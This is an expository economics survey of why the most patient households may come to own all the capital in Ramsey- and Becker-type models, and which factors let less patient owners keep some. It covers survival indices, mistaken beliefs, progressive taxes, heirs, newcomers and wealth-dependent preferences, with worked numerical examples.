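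Becker, Borissov and Dubey give a numerical example of such a cycle, in which two households can each pledge two periods of wages. Capital wears out completely each period. While it is scarce, an extra unit produces 8 units of output, but once the stock passes 1, an extra unit produces only half a unit. The stock alternates between 0.94 and 1.13. When it is low, its owner receives 7.5 units and total wages are 2. When it is high, its owner receives about 0.6 and total wages are 9.5.

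The numbers in this example are extreme. The patient household gives next period's wellbeing half the weight of this period's, which at a discount rate of 3% a year would make each period about 23 years long. It also consumes almost the same amount in both kinds of period (8.1 and 7.9 units), even though the return on its savings is sixteen times higher in one of them. By the saving rule, the value to the household of an extra unit of consumption must fall by three-quarters when its consumption rises by just over 2%. That corresponds to a γ of about 59, whereas the examples above used 1 or 2.

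An impatient household may also save, even at a poor interest rate, if its wage is about to collapse. A patient household that expects a much higher wage next period may sell its capital today. The ranking by patience is therefore reliable only when wages are fairly steady.

### The continuous-time result

Mitra and Sorger kept Becker's wages and no-borrowing constraint but returned to Ramsey's assumption that time is continuous. They proved that the unsettled cases then disappear. The most patient household owns all the capital from some finite date onwards. Total capital, the interest rate, wages and every household's consumption all converge to Becker's steady state, wherever the economy starts.

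The main step in the proof rules out cycles. Suppose total capital rises above its steady-state level, peaks and then starts to fall. At the peak, r is below everyone's discount rate, so every household that owns capital is reducing its consumption. Households without capital consume their wages, which peak at the same moment as capital and so can't be rising just afterwards. Total consumption therefore falls just after the peak. Output is momentarily flat, so more of it is left for investment and capital must be rising, which contradicts the assumption that it had just peaked.

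If capital rises above the steady-state level, it can't fall back below it, because it would have to peak first. Capital therefore eventually stays on one side of that level, and Mitra and Sorger show that it must then converge. The argument doesn't work in a model with discrete periods, because capital can jump from well below the steady-state level to well above it and back without passing through the values in between.

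Once capital settles down, so do wages, which removes the impatient households' remaining reason to save. A household that owns nothing will begin to save only if it expects its wage to fall fast enough that

γ × (yearly percentage fall in its wage) > ρ − r.

With logarithmic utility, a discount rate of 5% and an interest rate of 3%, an impatient household with no capital would save only if its wage were falling by more than 2% a year. Wages change more and more slowly as the economy approaches the steady state, so eventually no impatient household meets this condition.

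Mitra and Sorger also proved that the outcome is always efficient, which is not true of every economy in the version with periods. Efficient here means that no other path of investment could give the country more total consumption at some time without giving it less at another. This definition considers only totals, so even when the outcome is efficient, the most patient household and an impatient one might both want to agree to a loan that the no-borrowing constraint forbids.

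### How much the disagreement matters

Both versions have the same steady state, so the dispute is only about whether the economy reaches it. Most of the trouble seems to come from having too much happen in each period. Becker and Foias themselves showed that if more capital always brings its owners more total income, the most patient household ends up with all the capital and the cycles disappear. The 100-household economy meets this condition because capital owners always receive a third of output, and output rises with capital.

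Other production functions may not meet this condition. Economists measure how easily capital can replace labour by the elasticity of substitution, which is 1 in the 100-household economy. If all capital wears out within a period, more capital reduces its owners' total receipts whenever this elasticity is below the labour share, which is two-thirds in the example. An elasticity that low is plausible. But if a period is one year and only 5% of the capital wears out, the owners still have the other 95% at the end of the year. More capital then leaves them with less only if the elasticity is below about 0.05, which would make extra machines nearly useless without extra workers to run them.

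Small changes in timing can also restore convergence. In *On Equilibrium Dynamics with Many Agents and Wages Paid ex ante*, Borissov (2011) kept the periods but had firms pay wages before production instead of after, and found that the economy always converges. It also converges if households can borrow against one period of future wages, but not always if they can borrow against two. It seems unlikely that the long-run ownership of a country's capital depends on such details. In real economies, people save and invest on different dates and most capital lasts for years, so the smooth version is a better guide to the total. A farming society with one harvest a year might be closer to the version with periods.

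A more serious limitation is that both versions assume every household foresees all future wages and interest rates correctly, its discount rate never changes, and no taxes, deaths or new arrivals disturb the process. These conditions would have to hold for as long as the process takes. Mitra and Sorger prove only that the most patient household will own everything after some finite date. They give no upper limit on how far away that date is.

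Suppose the 100-household economy is already close to its steady state, with r at 3%, and one small household with logarithmic utility still owns an average share of the capital, worth about six years of its wages. If its discount rate is 10%, it will have spent all its capital after 12 years. At 5%, this takes 26 years. At 3.1%, its family will still own some capital two centuries later.

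## Who survives when the economy grows and the future is uncertain

In Becker's steady state, consumption is constant, so the curvature of utility doesn't affect who ends up with the capital. In a growing economy it does, and a patient household can lose its capital to a less patient one whose utility has less curvature (a lower γ). Under uncertainty, households that misjudge the odds are also at a disadvantage. Economists combine these traits into a single number, the survival index, and in the standard models the agent with the lowest index ends up with almost everything.

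### The index without risk

Suppose total consumption grows at a rate g. An agent keeps its share only if its own consumption also grows at g. By the saving rule its consumption grows at (r − ρ)/γ, so it keeps pace when

r = ρ + γg.

The right-hand side is the agent's survival index in an economy without risk. The agent's consumption grows more slowly than the economy if the interest rate is below this index, and faster if it is above.

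As in Becker's model, only one interest rate can last, and here it equals the lowest index in the population. Everyone with a higher index falls behind, though households that can't borrow against their future wages still lose only their capital. If the economy doesn't grow, the index is just ρ, so the most patient agent ends up owning most of the capital.

The table compares a patient agent (discount rate 1%, γ = 3) with a less patient one (discount rate 3%, γ = 1). The last column shows how long the loser's share of consumption takes to halve once the winner has nearly everything.

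| Growth per year | Index of the patient agent | Index of the less patient agent | Winner | Loser's share halves in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 3% | Patient | 35 years |
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 3.5% | Patient | 69 years |
| 1% | 4% | 4% | Neither | – |
| 2% | 7% | 5% | Less patient | 104 years |
| 5% | 16% | 8% | Less patient | 26 years |
| 10% | 31% | 13% | Less patient | 12 years |

At 2% growth, for example, r settles at 5%. The patient agent's consumption then grows at (5% − 1%)/3, or 1.33% a year, which is two-thirds of a percentage point slower than the economy.

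The more patient agent saves too little to keep up because it expects to have little use for extra money later. Anyone who keeps pace with a growing economy will be much richer in the future. At 2% growth, consumption doubles in 35 years. An extra unit is then worth half as much as today to the less patient agent, with γ = 1, but only an eighth as much to the patient agent, with γ = 3. After discounting for impatience as well, the less patient agent values the later unit at 18% of a unit today and the patient agent at 9%, so the patient agent consumes early. In a shrinking economy, its high γ would make it save for the leaner years.

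γ matters here because it determines how readily the agent shifts consumption between dates. Economists usually call it "risk aversion", but Blume and Easley point out that the name is misleading in this setting, since the same analysis applies in an economy without risk.

The faster the economy grows, the more curvature matters. At 2% growth, one agent's γ has to exceed another's by 0.5 to cancel a one-percentage-point advantage in the discount rate, while at 20% growth a difference of 0.05 is enough. The formula holds only if the lowest index is above the growth rate. Otherwise the agent with that index would have no best plan, like the agent with γ = 0.5 described earlier.

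### What a mistaken belief costs

When the future is uncertain, agents can disagree about it and bet on their disagreements. Suppose two equally patient investors bet once a year on a fair coin. Both have logarithmic utility, so each divides their savings between heads and tails in proportion to the probabilities they believe. The accurate investor puts half on each. The other thinks heads has a 60% chance, and puts 60% on heads and 40% on tails.

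When the coin lands heads, the mistaken investor's wealth relative to the accurate investor's is multiplied by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. When it lands tails, the factor is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. A year of each leaves the ratio at 0.96, so the mistaken investor falls behind by about 2% a year. In general, if p is the true probability of each outcome and q the believed one, the loss per bet is

sum over outcomes of p × ln(p/q).

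Statisticians call this quantity relative entropy. It is zero when the beliefs are correct and positive otherwise. It enters the survival index beside the discount rate:

index = ρ + γg + yearly loss from mistaken beliefs.

Patience can therefore make up for error. If the mistaken investor has a discount rate of 1% and the accurate one 3%, their indices without growth are 3.04% and 3%, so the advantage in patience almost cancels the mistake. But this assumes one bet a year. If they bet every month, the mistake adds about 24 percentage points a year to the mistaken investor's index, and no plausible difference in patience could offset that.

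The mistaken investor's share dwindles in nearly all sequences of tosses, but the average ratio of its fortune to the other investor's never changes, because the simple average of 1.2 and 0.8 is 1. A few sequences with many heads make the mistaken investor enormously rich and hold that average up. Kelly investing, which means maximising the expected logarithm of wealth, favours the strategy that wins in nearly all sequences over the one with the highest average.

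Bradford De Long and colleagues argued in 1991 that mistaken traders could thrive as a group even if almost all of them failed, because the wealth of the lucky few would grow so fast. Blume and Easley reply that this argument takes the limits in the wrong order, letting the number of traders go to infinity before time does, so that somebody is always lucky enough. In any finite group, each mistaken trader's share eventually shrinks towards zero, so the group's share does too.

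They also show that wealth in an example like the coin toss follows Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities using new evidence. If an investor's starting share of wealth is treated as the initial probability that the investor's beliefs are right, the later share equals the revised probability. Investors with mistaken beliefs therefore lose their share as evidence builds up against those beliefs. If nobody has the right odds, the investor whose odds are closest wins.

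### The theorems and their assumptions

Economists developed these results over about fifteen years as they gave traders more choices. In *Evolution and Market Behavior* (1992), Blume and Easley let traders follow fixed rules for saving and investing. The winner in this model is the trader described earlier, who saves the most and bets in proportion to the true odds. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley 2007) explains that rationality doesn't guarantee survival there. A rational trader whose utility isn't logarithmic may divide its bets differently and can lose to an irrational trader who saves the same fraction.

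Alvaro Sandroni (2000) let traders choose how much to save as well as how to invest. He found that if all traders are equally patient and some have correct expectations, only those with correct expectations survive. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this to every efficient allocation of consumption in an economy whose total consumption stays between fixed limits. They showed that survival then depends only on discount rates and beliefs. The curvature of utility doesn't matter because the economy can't grow forever, so the γg term is zero in the long run. Rational traders with high or low curvature are also no longer at a disadvantage because of how they invest, since they adjust their saving to offset it.

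The 2006 theorems require complete markets, in which traders can bet on every event they disagree about. Even in these markets, a very patient trader with mistaken beliefs can outlast all the accurate ones, and prices will then permanently reflect its mistakes.

Real traders learn, and the theorems partly cover this. Suppose several equally patient traders use Bayes' rule and start with beliefs that don't rule out the truth, but some have more unknown quantities to estimate. All of them eventually learn the truth, but those with more to estimate learn more slowly and still vanish. They vanish very slowly. With logarithmic utility, one extra unknown roughly halves a trader's relative wealth each time the elapsed time quadruples, for instance between year 100 and year 400, and again between year 400 and year 1,600. A difference in discount rates instead reduces the less patient trader's relative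 wealth by a constant percentage each year. The theory is less secure when traders both learn and differ in patience. *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (Massari, 2013) gave a counterexample to the 2006 theorem that was meant to say when such a trader vanishes. The simpler result for fixed beliefs about repeated, independent events doesn't rely on that theorem, since it follows from the law of large numbers.

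When traders with exactly equal indices disagree, none of them wins permanently. Each may hold nearly all the wealth for a while, after a run of events that it thought more likely than the others did. When there are at least four possible outcomes, an accurate but less patient trader can have the same index as several patient, mistaken ones and still vanish. This can happen if its beliefs lie in the middle of theirs, because one of the others will have bet more heavily on whatever happens.

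### How slowly the losers disappear

Yan brought growth, curvature and mistaken beliefs together in an economy whose growth is uncertain. Some investors know the average growth rate and others are permanently wrong about it. If σ is the volatility of growth, meaning how much it varies from year to year, an investor's index is

ρ + γg + ½ × (error in the believed growth rate / σ)².

Here g is the long-run growth rate, which is slightly below the simple average of yearly growth for the same reason that 1.2 times 0.8 is 0.96 rather than 1.

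With a volatility of 2%, overestimating the economy's growth rate by 0.2 percentage points adds 0.5 points to the index. An error of 0.4 points adds 2 points, which is enough to cancel the advantage of a 1% discount rate over a 3% one. Doubling the volatility cuts both increases to a quarter of their size, because the same error matters less when chance has more influence on the outcome.

An investor could easily hold such a belief for a lifetime, because with this volatility it takes about a century of data to distinguish an average growth rate of 2% from one of 2.4% with 95% confidence. Market selection against the error takes about as long. Yan's calibrations showed that selection against mistaken investors is "excessively slow" when everyone has the same preferences.

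QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences*, an online lecture with code, gives figures for the error of 0.2 points. The mistaken agent and an accurate one start with equal wealth and the same standard preferences. The accurate agent has a 76% chance of being ahead after 200 years, 87% after 500, 94% after 1,000 and 99% after 2,000. With logarithmic utility, the accurate agent typically needs about 440 years to reach 90% of the wealth, four times as long as the patient owner in the earlier example with discount rates of 1% and 3%.

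Yan also found that slight differences in preferences can let an irrational investor dominate. At 2% growth, having a γ of 2.3 instead of 2 raises an investor's index by 0.6 points, while the error of 0.2 points raises it by 0.5. The mistaken investor with γ = 2 therefore has the lower index and beats an equally patient, accurate investor with γ = 2.3. It would be hard to measure anyone's γ precisely enough to predict this.

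Disagreement can make wealth very unequal long before it eliminates the losers, which may take centuries. In a 2023 model by Jean-Philippe Bouchaud and Roger Farmer, a million equally patient agents with the same income bet every week on a public event. As in the coin example, when the event happens, each agent's wealth is multiplied by the probability it gave the event divided by the probability implied by market prices. Agents die after 50 years on average, and newcomers with random beliefs replace them, so no agent ends up with all the wealth.

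Bouchaud and Farmer reported a Gini coefficient of 0.70 for this economy, on a scale where 0 means equal wealth and 1 means one agent owns it all. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Nonergodicity, and Wealth Inequality*, Toda (2026) found that they had averaged the wealth of each line of successive agents over 250 dates, which smooths out most of the differences. At a single date, after 300 years of trading, the Gini coefficient is 0.883 and the median agent has about 0.5% of the average wealth, rather than the reported 39%. The correction strengthens their main point that disagreement produces inequality, but it removes the close match they claimed with real wealth data.

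We can learn little about accuracy from the model because it sets the event's probability equal to the average opinion, so agents have no outside truth to discover. Extreme inequality arises in the model even though all agents discount the future at the same rate, so such inequality isn't evidence of differences in patience.

### When people compare themselves with others

The index ranks agents by how fast the value of extra consumption falls as the economy grows. That depends on more than γ if people judge their consumption against other people's. Muraviev (2012), in *Market Selection with Learning and Catching Up with the Joneses*, gave agents a standard of living that follows the economy's past output, and assumed that they care about their consumption relative to it. If the standard rises by β% whenever output rises by 1%, the agent's effective curvature is

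γ + (1 − γ)β.

This equals γ when β is 0, but when β is 1 it equals 1 regardless of γ. In that case, an agent whose consumption grows as fast as the economy feels no richer, because the standard has risen just as fast. The γ terms cancel, so among agents with accurate beliefs, the most patient wins again at any growth rate.

When β is above 1, an agent feels poorer as the economy grows, so it values later consumption more and saves for it. This effect is stronger at higher γ, so the ranking by curvature reverses. If both agents from the table have a β of 1.2 and the economy grows at 2%, the patient agent's effective curvature falls from 3 to 0.6 and its index from 7% to 2.2%. The other agent's index stays at 5%, so the patient agent now wins, though it would have lost without the comparison.

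Muraviev's agents also learn about growth from a public signal, and some of them misjudge how informative it is. In one of his examples, the signal's true correlation with changes in the growth rate is 0.5. An agent who believes the correlation is zero, and so ignores the signal, outlasts one who believes it is 0.95. Their errors are about the same size, but the second agent keeps betting heavily on a signal that is partly noise.

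So the index has to describe an agent's whole pattern of behaviour and can't be computed from discount rates alone. *Survival in speculative markets* (Dindo, 2019) generalises this by defining effective discount factors and effective beliefs, which describe how an agent actually spreads its consumption across dates and possible events.

### When nobody can bet against the optimist

Accurate agents profit from other people's mistakes only if they can take the other side of the bet. Blume and Easley built an example in which they can't. Two equally patient traders buy the only asset on the market, and each unit invested will certainly return 2. One trader knows this, but the other believes it will return 3.

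Both traders have γ = 0.5, so they save more when they expect a higher return. The accurate trader saves a quarter of its wealth each period and the optimist saves three-eighths. Both receive the same return of 2, so the ratio of the optimist's wealth to the accurate trader's grows by half every period. If they start with equal wealth, the accurate trader has less than 3% of their combined wealth after nine periods.

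The optimist wins because its mistake makes it save more, as patience would. If the traders could also buy a security that pays only when the asset returns 3, the optimist would spend money on it and lose, and the accurate trader would survive. The result also depends on γ, the curvature of utility. With logarithmic utility, expected returns don't affect saving, so the optimist would have no advantage. With γ above 1, optimism would make the optimist save less, and the accurate trader would win.

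Even a patient trader with accurate beliefs may not survive. Blume and Easley describe a model by Pablo Beker and Subir Chattopadhyay in which the only assets are money and one risky asset, and a trader with correct beliefs and little impatience is driven out. These examples show what can happen in incomplete markets, but not how often it does. Most real markets are incomplete, though, because nobody can trade a claim on every event that people disagree about.

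### Separating risk from timing

In standard utility, γ measures both how much an agent dislikes risk and how reluctant it is to let its consumption vary over time. *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences* (Borovička 2020) uses a separate parameter for each. Agents with less accurate beliefs can then survive indefinitely, or take over, for a broad range of plausible values of these parameters, even when markets are complete and all agents are equally patient.

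Suppose an accurate agent owns nearly everything, and a small optimist believes growth is half a percentage point higher than it is. The accurate agent's wealth sets prices, so risky assets look cheap to the optimist. If the optimist is willing to shift consumption over time, these apparent bargains make it save more. It can then "outsave" its extinction, as Borovička (2013) puts it in a working version of the same paper.

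QuantEcon's formulas give the size of each effect. Suppose volatility is 2%, risk aversion is 5, and consumption growth rises by 1.5 points when the interest rate rises by one point. The optimist then borrows to invest 3.5 times its wealth in the risky asset, and its wealth grows 0.84% a year faster than the accurate agent's. It gains 0.50% from the higher average return on risky assets and 0.56% from saving more, but loses 0.23% because its wealth is more volatile.

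With standard utility and γ = 5, a one-point rise in the interest rate would raise consumption growth by only 0.2 points. The same optimist would then feel rich and spend more. It would lose 0.90% a year from the extra spending and fall behind by 0.63% a year overall.

If the optimist in the first case grows until it owns nearly everything, it sets prices and the accurate agent finds the bargains. The accurate agent's wealth then grows 0.79% a year faster than the optimist's, so neither can eliminate the other. When risk aversion is above about 11, however, the accurate agent does not recover, and the optimist eventually owns everything.

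How often this happens in reality depends on people's preferences. The preference values Borovička favours are common in finance because they help models match asset prices, but that is weaker evidence than measurements of how individuals save. Survival is harder if consumption responds less to interest rates. With a response of 0.5 instead of 1.5, the small optimist survives only if its risk aversion is above 9.6.

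Borovička's agents are equally patient, but his formulas can also be used to work out how large an advantage in patience would overturn his results. In the first case above, each extra percentage point on the optimist's discount rate raises its yearly spending by 1.5% of its wealth. Its advantage of 0.84% can therefore offset a discount rate up to 0.56 points above the accurate agent's. If the accurate agent has a discount rate of 1% and the optimist 1.5%, both survive, so the more patient agent never gets everything, but the optimist loses if its rate is 2%.

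## What lets less patient owners keep some capital

In Becker's steady state, a household with a discount rate of 4% sells all its capital when the interest rate is 3%. It has no reason to stop halfway, because it still earns 3% on whatever capital remains and is as impatient as before. A less patient household will keep some capital if its return rises or its impatience falls as it gets poorer. It may also own some if deaths, gifts or new arrivals keep changing the set of owners before the most patient can buy everyone out.

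### Progressive taxes

Under a progressive income tax, people with higher incomes pay a larger share of each extra pound, so a rich household keeps less of the return on a machine than a poor one does. Sarte (1997), in *Progressive taxation and income inequality in dynamic competitive equilibrium*, showed that households with different discount rates can then coexist in the long run without the most patient owning everything. As Wang and Suen (2017), in *Diversity and Economic Performance in a Model with Progressive Taxation*, write the condition, each household saves or spends until

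discount rate = r × (1 − marginal tax rate),

where the marginal tax rate is the tax on the last pound of income. Suppose r is 6%, every household earns a wage of £30,000, and the marginal rate rises by one percentage point for every £3,000 of income.

| Discount rate | Marginal tax rate | Income | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 50% | £150,000 | £2 million |
| 4% | 33% | £100,000 | £1.17 million |
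| 5% | 17% | £50,000 | £330,000 |

If the most patient household had £3 million, its marginal tax rate would be 70% and its after-tax return 1.8%, so it would start to spend its capital. Becker's proof relies on all households comparing their discount rates with the same return, which the tax prevents. More patient households are still wealthier, and the most patient of the three owns 57% of their combined capital.

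A flat tax doesn't have this effect. If every household pays 50%, each keeps half of r, and Becker's argument still holds with the after-tax return in place of r. Wang and Suen note that only the most patient then own anything. With a lowest discount rate of 3%, r settles at 6% before tax. In the 100-household economy, output and wages would be about 15% lower than without the tax, leaving aside what the government does with the revenue. The progressive tax in the table lowers output and wages by the same amount, because r is 6% there too, so the less patient households get a share of a smaller stock of capital.

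A flat tax doesn't slow the divergence between two optimising owners whose utility functions have equal curvature, because the difference between their growth rates doesn't depend on the interest rate. If they save fixed fractions of their income instead, a 50% tax halves the speed at which they diverge.

The more discount rates differ, the higher the top tax rate must be for less patient households to keep capital. A household with a discount rate of 5% won't hold capital unless the interest rate, r, is at least 5%. At that interest rate, a household with a discount rate of 3% stops saving only if it pays at least 40% tax on its last pound of income. If its discount rate were 1%, the tax would have to reach 80%. When the top rate is too low, the patient household keeps saving and pushes r down until the least patient hold no capital. With a top rate of 20% and a lowest discount rate of 3%,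 r can't stay above 3.75%, so households with discount rates of 4% and 5% end up with none.

Tax brackets also have to rise with average income. In *Growth Effects of Progressive Taxes*, Li and Sarte (2003) let each household's tax rate depend on its income relative to the average. If the brackets stayed fixed while everyone got richer, all households would eventually pay the top rate. The tax would then be flat in practice, and the most patient households would begin to buy out the others. Li and Sarte also remark that rich people in developing economies often spend resources on escaping tax altogether. If the owners of the largest fortunes escape the tax, they have no reason to stop accumulating.

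Li and Sarte chose discount rates for five groups of households so that their model reproduced the American distribution of income in 1997. The rates ranged only from about 0.9% to 3.8%. By their formulas, the most patient fifth has nearly 12 times the income of the least patient fifth and faces a marginal tax rate of about 57%, compared with 11%. So small differences in patience could produce a great deal of inequality even under a steep tax. This isn't evidence that patience explains American inequality, because households in the model differ only in patience, and Li and Sarte say they used those differences mainly for convenience.

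Real tax codes usually have brackets instead of a smoothly rising rate. Suppose the pre-tax return r is 6% and the marginal tax rate jumps from 20% to 40% at an income of £50,000. A household earns 4.8% after tax below the threshold and 3.6% above it, so every household with a discount rate between those figures settles at £50,000. A household whose discount rate equals one of the two returns can settle at any income in that bracket. *The Dynamics of Growth and Income Inequality under Progressive Taxation* (Koyuncu and Turnovsky, 2016) reports Gerhard Sorger's finding that constant-rate brackets can allow infinitely many long-run distributions. In that case, starting wealth has a lasting effect.

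A more progressive tax doesn't always reduce inequality. Sarte found that income inequality can rise as the tax becomes more progressive. Carroll and Young (2009), in *The Long Run Effects of Changes in Tax Progressivity*, found that greater progressivity reduced income inequality but increased wealth inequality. One possible reason is that the long-run condition fixes each household's total income, including its wage. In Wang and Suen's model, an equally patient surgeon and cleaner end up with the same income before tax, so the surgeon must own less capital than the cleaner, or even be in debt. Koyuncu and Turnovsky, using a model in which households differ only in patience and starting capital, found that a more progressive tax reduces both kinds of inequality, but also economic growth. Wealth adjusts slowly, because the rich have to save less for many years before their share falls much.

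Under a progressive tax, the amount of capital in the steady state depends on everyone's discount rate, not only on the lowest one as in Becker's model. Wang and Suen compared populations with the same average discount rate but different spreads. If the marginal tax rate rises more and more slowly with income, as it does in the schedules economists have fitted to American data, a population with a wider spread accumulates more capital. The less patient pay lower marginal rates than they would if everyone were alike, and this raises capital by more than the higher rates on the patient reduce it.

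Taxes are especially effective against large fortunes if they exempt small ones. Saez's *Optimal Progressive Capital Income Taxes in the Infinite Horizon Model* studies a tax on capital income above a threshold, in a model where people differ only in their starting wealth. Owners above the threshold run down their wealth to that level. To have the same effect on unusually patient owners, the tax would have to push their after-tax return below their own discount rate.

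### Owners who notice their effect on the interest rate

Even without a tax, large owners may stop saving if they realise that their saving lowers r. Becker assumed that they don't realise this. Sorger instead let households account for their influence on the capital market and found a long-run equilibrium in which every household owns some capital, as Alcalá, Tohmé and Dabús (2016) report in *Strategic Growth with Recursive Preferences*.

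Suppose one more unit of capital lowers r by a small amount m. An owner with k units then loses m × k on the capital it already has, so the last unit it adds is worth only r − mk. In the long run, it holds

k = (r − ρ)/m.

If r is 6%, households with discount rates of 3%, 4% and 5% have gaps of 3, 2 and 1 points, so they own a half, a third and a sixth of the capital. The most patient household could buy more, but it would lose more on its existing capital than it would gain from the purchase.

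This works only if there are few owners. If each of the three households stands for a thousand separate families, Becker's result holds again. The patient families would have to act together like a cartel to hold back, and each would gain by cheating.

### Heirs with different patience

Ramsey's two classes last only if families pass on their patience along with their property. In *Heterogeneous time preference and the distribution of wealth*, Andolfatto and Redekop (1998) model people who each have a fixed discount rate and a constant yearly risk of death. When someone dies, an heir receives the fortune but draws a new discount rate at random.

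Capital doesn't concentrate because a patient person's fortune may go to an impatient heir. The risk of death alone wouldn't prevent concentration. People in this model don't plan for their heirs, so the risk acts like extra impatience. With r at 6% and a 2% risk of death, people with discount rates below about 4% build up capital and the rest run it down. Everyone faces the same risk, so it doesn't change who is more patient than whom.

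Suppose two families live on their capital and have logarithmic utility. The head of each generation owns the capital for 50 years and has a discount rate of either 1% or 3%. Over those 50 years, the ratio of a patient head's capital to an impatient head's grows by a factor of about 2.7. If a coin toss decides each heir's discount rate, neither family has a permanent advantage.

But the gap between them can become very large, because the effects of several patient heirs in a row add up. After 50 generations, it would be quite normal for one family to be 150 times as rich as the other. Wages keep the gap from growing forever, since an heir who inherits nothing can still save from their wage. Andolfatto and Redekop also cap each person's capital, though they say the cap is there for technical reasons and that death is what really stops people from accumulating indefinitely.

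The outcome depends heavily on how closely heirs resemble their parents. Suppose each heir keeps the parent's discount rate nine times out of ten and otherwise gets one by coin toss. A family then goes ten generations on average before the next toss. Over 500 years, the ratio of a consistently patient family's capital to a consistently impatient family's would rise by a factor of about 22,000. Families would still trade places eventually, but in any one century they would look much like Ramsey's two classes.

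Andolfatto and Redekop say that by adjusting how patience varies in the population, they could explain any distribution of wealth, or any distribution of labour income. Fitting one of these distributions is therefore weak evidence for their model. They point out that its predictions about how wealth, income and age go together are much more specific. For example, among people who live long enough, the patient should retire and live on their investments, while the impatient should end up with only their wages.

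Discount rates might also change at random within a lifetime. The economists Per Krusell and Anthony Smith added such changes to a model in which people save against unpredictable earnings. According to Suen (2012), in *Time Preference and the Distributions of Wealth and Income*, this brought the concentration of wealth at the top in the model much closer to that in the United States. So temporary differences in patience make wealth more unequal than equal patience would, but less unequal than permanent differences would.

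Unpredictable earnings give impatient people a reason to own some capital, as insurance against a bad year. If everyone saves for this reason, total capital is higher and r is lower. Miao (2002) showed in *Stationary Equilibria of Economies with a Continuum of Heterogeneous Consumers* that with limits on borrowing, r settles below even the lowest discount rate.

### Newcomers who start with nothing

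In Becker's model the same households exist forever, whereas in Bouché and Pakhnin's model new households keep arriving without any capital, and the existing ones take no account of them. Population growth in Ramsey-style models is usually different, because a birth just enlarges a family that already owns property and plans for all its members (Groth 2015, *The Basic Representative Agent Model*).

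The newcomers raise the long-run interest rate, r. If r were equal to the lowest discount rate, even the most patient newcomers would consume their wages, and capital per person would shrink as the population grew. So r has to be high enough for patient newcomers to save. Bouché and Pakhnin found that, when capital and labour are substitutes in production, there is one steady state in per-person terms, in which either only the most patient own capital or some of the less patient do too.

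With a steady wage, newcomers begin to save only if r is above their own discount rate, so the second most patient group owns capital only if r settles above that group's rate. Suppose a tenth of newcomers have a discount rate of 3% and the others have 4% or more, utility is logarithmic, and production works as in the 100-household economy. If the population grows by 1% a year, r settles at about 3.7%, and only the most patient own capital. If it grows by 2%, the most patient don't save enough to supply capital for all the newcomers, and r would be about 4.4% if nobody else saved. Households with a discount rate of 4% therefore save too, and r settles between 4% and 4.4%.

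There is a limit to how far this can go. If patient households' wealth grew faster than the population forever, capital per person could not stay constant. In an economy without productivity growth, this means that

r < lowest discount rate + γ × population growth.

With logarithmic utility and 1% population growth, anyone whose discount rate is more than one percentage point above the lowest will never own capital. If γ is 2, the gap can be two points. Without newcomers, it falls to zero, as in Becker's model.

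Even when the most patient families together own everything, no single family does. In the example with 1% population growth, an old patient family's wealth grows by about 0.7% a year in the long run, so its share of the total keeps falling.

Bouché and Pakhnin show that public debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy to capital can each move the economy from the first form to the second. All three probably work by raising the return to savers. Government bonds absorb savings that would otherwise have gone into capital, a wage tax leaves patient newcomers less to save, and a subsidy adds to the return directly. A wage tax can therefore increase the number of owners without making workers better off.

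### Preferences that change with wealth

Hirofumi Uzawa, Robert Lucas, Nancy Stokey and Larry Epstein replaced the fixed discount rate with one that rises as people get richer. Each person then accumulates capital until their discount rate reaches r. Suppose one person's discount rate starts at 1% and another's at 3%, and both rise by one percentage point for every £20,000 of yearly consumption. If r is 5%, the first person stops accumulating when their consumption reaches £80,000 a year, and the second at £40,000. With wages of £30,000 each, they own £1 million and £200,000 of capital. In *Optimal growth with many consumers*, Stokey and Lucas (1984) found a single steady state of this sort, which the economy approaches from any starting point.

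The assumption that wealth makes people impatient works well mathematically, but it may not be true. Andolfatto and Redekop object that people who have accumulated wealth don't tend to accumulate less as they grow richer. Alcalá and colleagues say that recent theory and experiments favour Fisher's opposite assumption, that poverty makes people impatient.

Starting wealth also matters more in Fisher's version. Suppose everyone has a discount rate of 4% when they consume less than £50,000 a year and 2% when they consume more. If r is 3%, people who start well above the threshold will save and people who start well below it will spend what they have, even though they all have the same preferences.

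People may also want wealth for its own sake, because it brings status or because they enjoy accumulating it. Suen added this to Becker's model. A household will then keep capital even when r is below its discount rate, provided that

discount rate − r = value of owning one more pound / value of consuming one more pound.

As a household sells its capital, it values each remaining unit more, and at some point it stops selling. Suppose r is 2.5% and the household's utility is logarithmic in both consumption and wealth, with wealth weighted a tenth as much as consumption. A household with a discount rate of 3% will end up with capital worth about 40 years of its wages, one with a rate of 5% will keep 4.4 years' worth, and one with a rate of 10% will keep 1.4.

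Everyone keeps some wealth, but a gap of two points in discount rates still produces a ninefold gap in wealth. Suen found that a version of the model fitted to American data had many households with little wealth and a few with enormous fortunes, as in reality. Wealth inequality fell as he gave wealth more weight in preferences. The model couldn't explain why earnings differ so much until he also let patient people invest more in education.

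The effect of weakness of will depends on how economists model it. One model is present bias, in which people give extra weight to today over all later dates. Suppose an owner with logarithmic utility lives on capital, has a discount rate of ρ, and also multiplies the weight on all later dates by β. This owner saves exactly like an unbiased owner with a discount rate of ρ/β. If ρ is 3% and β is 0.7, that rate is 4.3%, so the owner loses out to an unbiased owner with a rate of 4%. Present bias can change which owner ends up with most capital, but there is still only one such owner. Drugeon and Wigniolle (2019), in *On a Simple Equilibrium with Heterogeneous Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting Agents*, also found that a single agent stands out in the long run, the one whose preferences give the highest value of a combined coefficient.

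In an earlier model, the same two economists assumed that people find it unpleasant to resist spending what they have. According to Alcalá and colleagues, this allows people with different discount rates to keep both wealth and consumption in the long run. The most patient person may even end up consuming less than the others. This is probably because a larger fortune is more tempting to spend, which discourages saving more as wealth grows, much as a progressive tax does.

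### Insecure property

The risk that somebody will seize their capital discourages owners from saving, just as the risk of death does. Like a flat tax, a risk that is the same for everyone reduces total capital without changing who is most willing to save. But a patient household that loses everything has to start again from its wages, like a newcomer, and while it does so r may be high enough for less patient households to save.

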